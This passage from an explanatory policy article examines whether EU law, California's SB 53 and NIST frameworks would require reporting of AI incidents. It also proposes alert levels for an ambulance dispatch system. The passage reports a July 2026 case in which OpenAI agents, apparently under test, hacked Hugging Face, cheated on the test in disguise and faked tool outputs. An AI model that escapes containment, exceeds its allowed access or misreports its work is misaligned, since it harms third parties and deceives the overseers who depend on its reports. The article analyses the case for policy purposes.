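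Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 places no reporting duty on organisations that only use a model. But any member of the public, including the victim of an attack, may submit a report.

### The July intrusion under each definition

Article 73 of the AI Act would be hard to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were not part of a high-risk system, and the attack caused no death and no known irreversible disruption. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market.

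The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits better because it names cyberattacks. If the code applied, OpenAI would have had to report by about 25 July, five days after it linked its own agents to the attack. But most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and it is unclear whether the code covers a model that may never go on sale. The code is more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, if OpenAI had released that model in Europe by then.

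Under SB 53, three of the four categories drop out because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the remaining category days after OpenAI's first announcement and concluded that the incident was arguably not reportable. They broke the definition into parts:

- Deception of the developer was possible but unproven, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks.
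- The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on particular programs and not on a real company.
- Materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show. The agents did little damage, and almost any gain in a model's abilities could increase the risk somewhat.

The outside investigators' later findings about disguised cheating and faked tool outputs make it easier to argue that there was deception, but the dispute over catastrophic risk remains. One can argue that agents able to hack a company unaided have made a billion-dollar attack more likely, or that a break-in aimed at cheating on a test is too remote from such an attack.

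California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, before OpenAI and the investigators published their detailed accounts, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The state's attorney general has nevertheless announced an investigation.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the same doubts arise there. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, and a reporting law is supposed to produce this information. Even a compulsory report might have revealed little, because OpenAI could have supplied the four items California requires without mentioning that its staff had noticed the message board in May.

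Public databases, which impose no duties, recorded the intrusion without such difficulty. The volunteer-edited AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gathers twelve reports about it. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* labels the intrusion an AI incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure, though that term overstates the role of a site for sharing models. A machine wrote the label, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

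### A silent loss of quality

The fault that sent some of Claude's users to the wrong servers in 2025 fits none of California's categories of reportable incidents. It involved no theft or deception, and nobody lost control of a model. Under the EU's rules it counts as a malfunction, but a malfunction must be reported only if it leads to one of the harms those rules list.

| Rule | July 2026 intrusion | Weeks of worse answers |
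|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not reportable | Only if a high-risk system used the model and serious harm followed |
| EU code of practice | Probably reportable, if the code covers the models involved | Only if serious harm followed |
| SB 53 | Not reportable according to state officials, but open to argument | Not reportable |

If the ambulance service's system had sent its calls to Claude, and a misrouted request had led to a fatal delay, the system's provider would have had to report the death. But the provider could not have seen which server handled the request. Only Anthropic could have seen that, and it took about a month to find the fault and deploy a fix. The ten-day limit would have been of little use if nobody had suspected the software.

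Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment makes a breach punishable by a fine, but Article 25 is among the postponed rules. Until it applies, a company that builds on another developer's model has to negotiate a contract clause requiring notice of faults. The clause should cover unexplained changes in quality as well as security breaches.

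### NIST's voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations. Its Cybersecurity Framework, last revised in 2024, divides security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

Detect covers continuous monitoring and the analysis of suspicious events. An organisation should combine information from several sources, estimate how far a problem extends, and declare an incident when events meet criteria it set beforehand. Respond begins with that declaration. Staff check and rank the incident, escalate it if necessary, look for the cause, notify those affected and contain the damage.

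In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that adapts the framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. For each of the framework's outcomes, it suggests a priority and describes what is different about AI. Like the original, it describes results to aim for and leaves the choice of detectors and thresholds to the organisation.

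In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined what hinders such monitoring. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks into themes, and the team grouped monitoring into six categories. The examples in this table apply these categories to the ambulance service.

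| Category | Main question | Possible anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Fewer urgent ratings for older callers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Rankings arrive 20 seconds late |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Staff accept every ranking without checking it |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | An unknown account changes the settings |
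| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | A week of logs is missing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Ambulances reach poorer districts later than before |

Participants complained that they lacked guidance on what to do after detection. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another did not know where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and the July intrusion involved both. Rao and colleagues also found that incident databases use different criteria and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

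This is evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it does not show how many organisations lack a plan. Attendees had an interest in monitoring, so organisations that do none may have been unrepresented. Compliance monitoring came up less than most other categories, perhaps because few of the legal duties had taken effect by spring 2025.

### Connecting an alert to a regulator

An organisation can start with an inventory of its AI systems. For each system, it should list the purpose, provider, underlying model and version, people affected, location of the logs and applicable laws. If the ambulance service does not know that its dispatch software uses Claude, it cannot connect a drop in accuracy with a fault that Anthropic has announced.

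Each alert needs a named owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The owner must be able to get a decision, even if they cannot repair the system themselves. In the ambulance service, a data analyst may notice the change among older callers, but a clinician has to judge whether it is dangerous, and a manager must have the authority to switch off the ranking.

The severity level determines how quickly an anomaly is recorded and reported. The internal time limits in the scheme below are only examples, but the last column follows the AI Act.

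| Level | Event | Decision | Outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call handler corrects one odd ranking | Weekly review by the analyst | None |
| 2 | Urgent ratings fall for one group, with no sign yet of danger | Clinician, the same day | Provider |
| 3 | Wrong rankings could delay urgent help | Duty manager, within an hour; suspend the system | Provider and authority, without undue delay |
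| 4 | A patient dies, and the ranking may be the cause | Duty manager, at once; preserve the evidence | Provider immediately, then the authority; the provider reports within ten days |

An alert's level should depend on the possible harm as well as on how unusual the measurement is. An anomaly score of 9 for a harmless surge in calls on New Year's Eve deserves less attention than a score of 3 for missed heart attacks. If one system produces several low-level alerts in a short period, somebody should also review them together.

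The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. The Mayo Clinic found the cause of its artery-mapping failures only in an annual review. A hospital that deleted logs after six months would have lost half the evidence before such a review. But data protection law is a reason to delete logs sooner, because they may contain patients' names and symptoms. A sensible compromise is to keep the full content briefly and retain scores, software versions and decisions for longer. When an investigation starts, the organisation should suspend deletion of the relevant records.

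Finally, somebody should write down in advance which authority receives which report, by when and through which form, because one event can trigger several reporting deadlines. A theft of patient data from the dispatch system, for example, might require reports under data protection and cybersecurity law as well as the AI Act. Lawmakers have removed some of the overlap. For AI in medical devices, such as a chest X-ray model, Article 73 requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights, and other incidents are reported under the medical device rules. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the same limit for financial firms, which already report computer failures under another EU law.

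### How much companies should have to report

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that developers know far more about their models than governments do and have reasons to stay silent. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that voluntary reporting by developers was inconsistent and not always sufficient. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. The public learned about the July intrusion because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. In Tech Policy Press, the advocacy group Public Citizen called on the US Congress to consider mandatory incident reports.

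In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the duty under SB 53 to cover models in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it. The proposed wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not necessarily the message board and port sweep that came before it.

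Even a duty to report those early signs would have prevented the attack only if the deadline had been short. Under a 15-day deadline counted from the port sweep on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents took their first credentials from Hugging Face.

Opponents object to the cost of compliance. Fortune (2025) quotes Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who feared that start-ups would face 50 different sets of state rules. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 53, called this fear "overblown" because the law applies only to developers that spend enormous sums on computing. That is a good answer for SB 53, but not for the AI Act, whose duties will also apply to small companies that sell hiring or dispatch software. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because the law bases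 its rules on demonstrated risks and leaves developers room to experiment. The July intrusion weakens that defence because it was a demonstrated failure, yet in the state's view it fell outside the definition.

A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, but may decide how thorough they are, it has a reason to do fewer. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for these assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports and, in an emergency, send a short notice first and the details later.

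Another objection to reporting is privacy. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that activity logs may contain personal data which a company cannot legally share without consent, and that even timestamps can help an outsider identify a user. A report about the ambulance system could usually give the number of affected calls, the patients' age groups and the software version without including a recording. A death is harder to anonymise, because the date and town may be enough to identify the patient. Filing reports confidentially protects people and trade secrets, but it keeps other ambulance services from learning that their software may have the same fault.

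Over-reporting gives regulators the same precision problem that analysts face. Suppose organisations in one country find 100,000 anomalies a year in high-risk systems, and 100 of these involve serious harm or a near miss.

| Reporting rule | Reports a year | Important cases included | Precision | Reading time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every anomaly | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 50,000 hours |
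| Unexplained anomalies with a plausible route to serious harm | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 500 hours |
| Serious harm only | 40 | 40 | 100% | 20 hours |

The first rule would occupy about 30 full-time officials, who would soon start to skim the reports. The last rule is close to Article 73 and would catch none of the 60 near misses. The middle rule would catch most of them with a reasonable amount of work, but it depends on companies' judgement of what is plausible. The staff who dismissed the port sweep might have judged that it did not qualify. A regulator could check such judgements by examining a random sample of the alerts that companies closed without a report.

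More reports also require people who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi (2026), says California still has to decide how to triage incident information, and recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena expect that agencies will need more staff and probably outside auditors, and that states will have to pass some reports to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.
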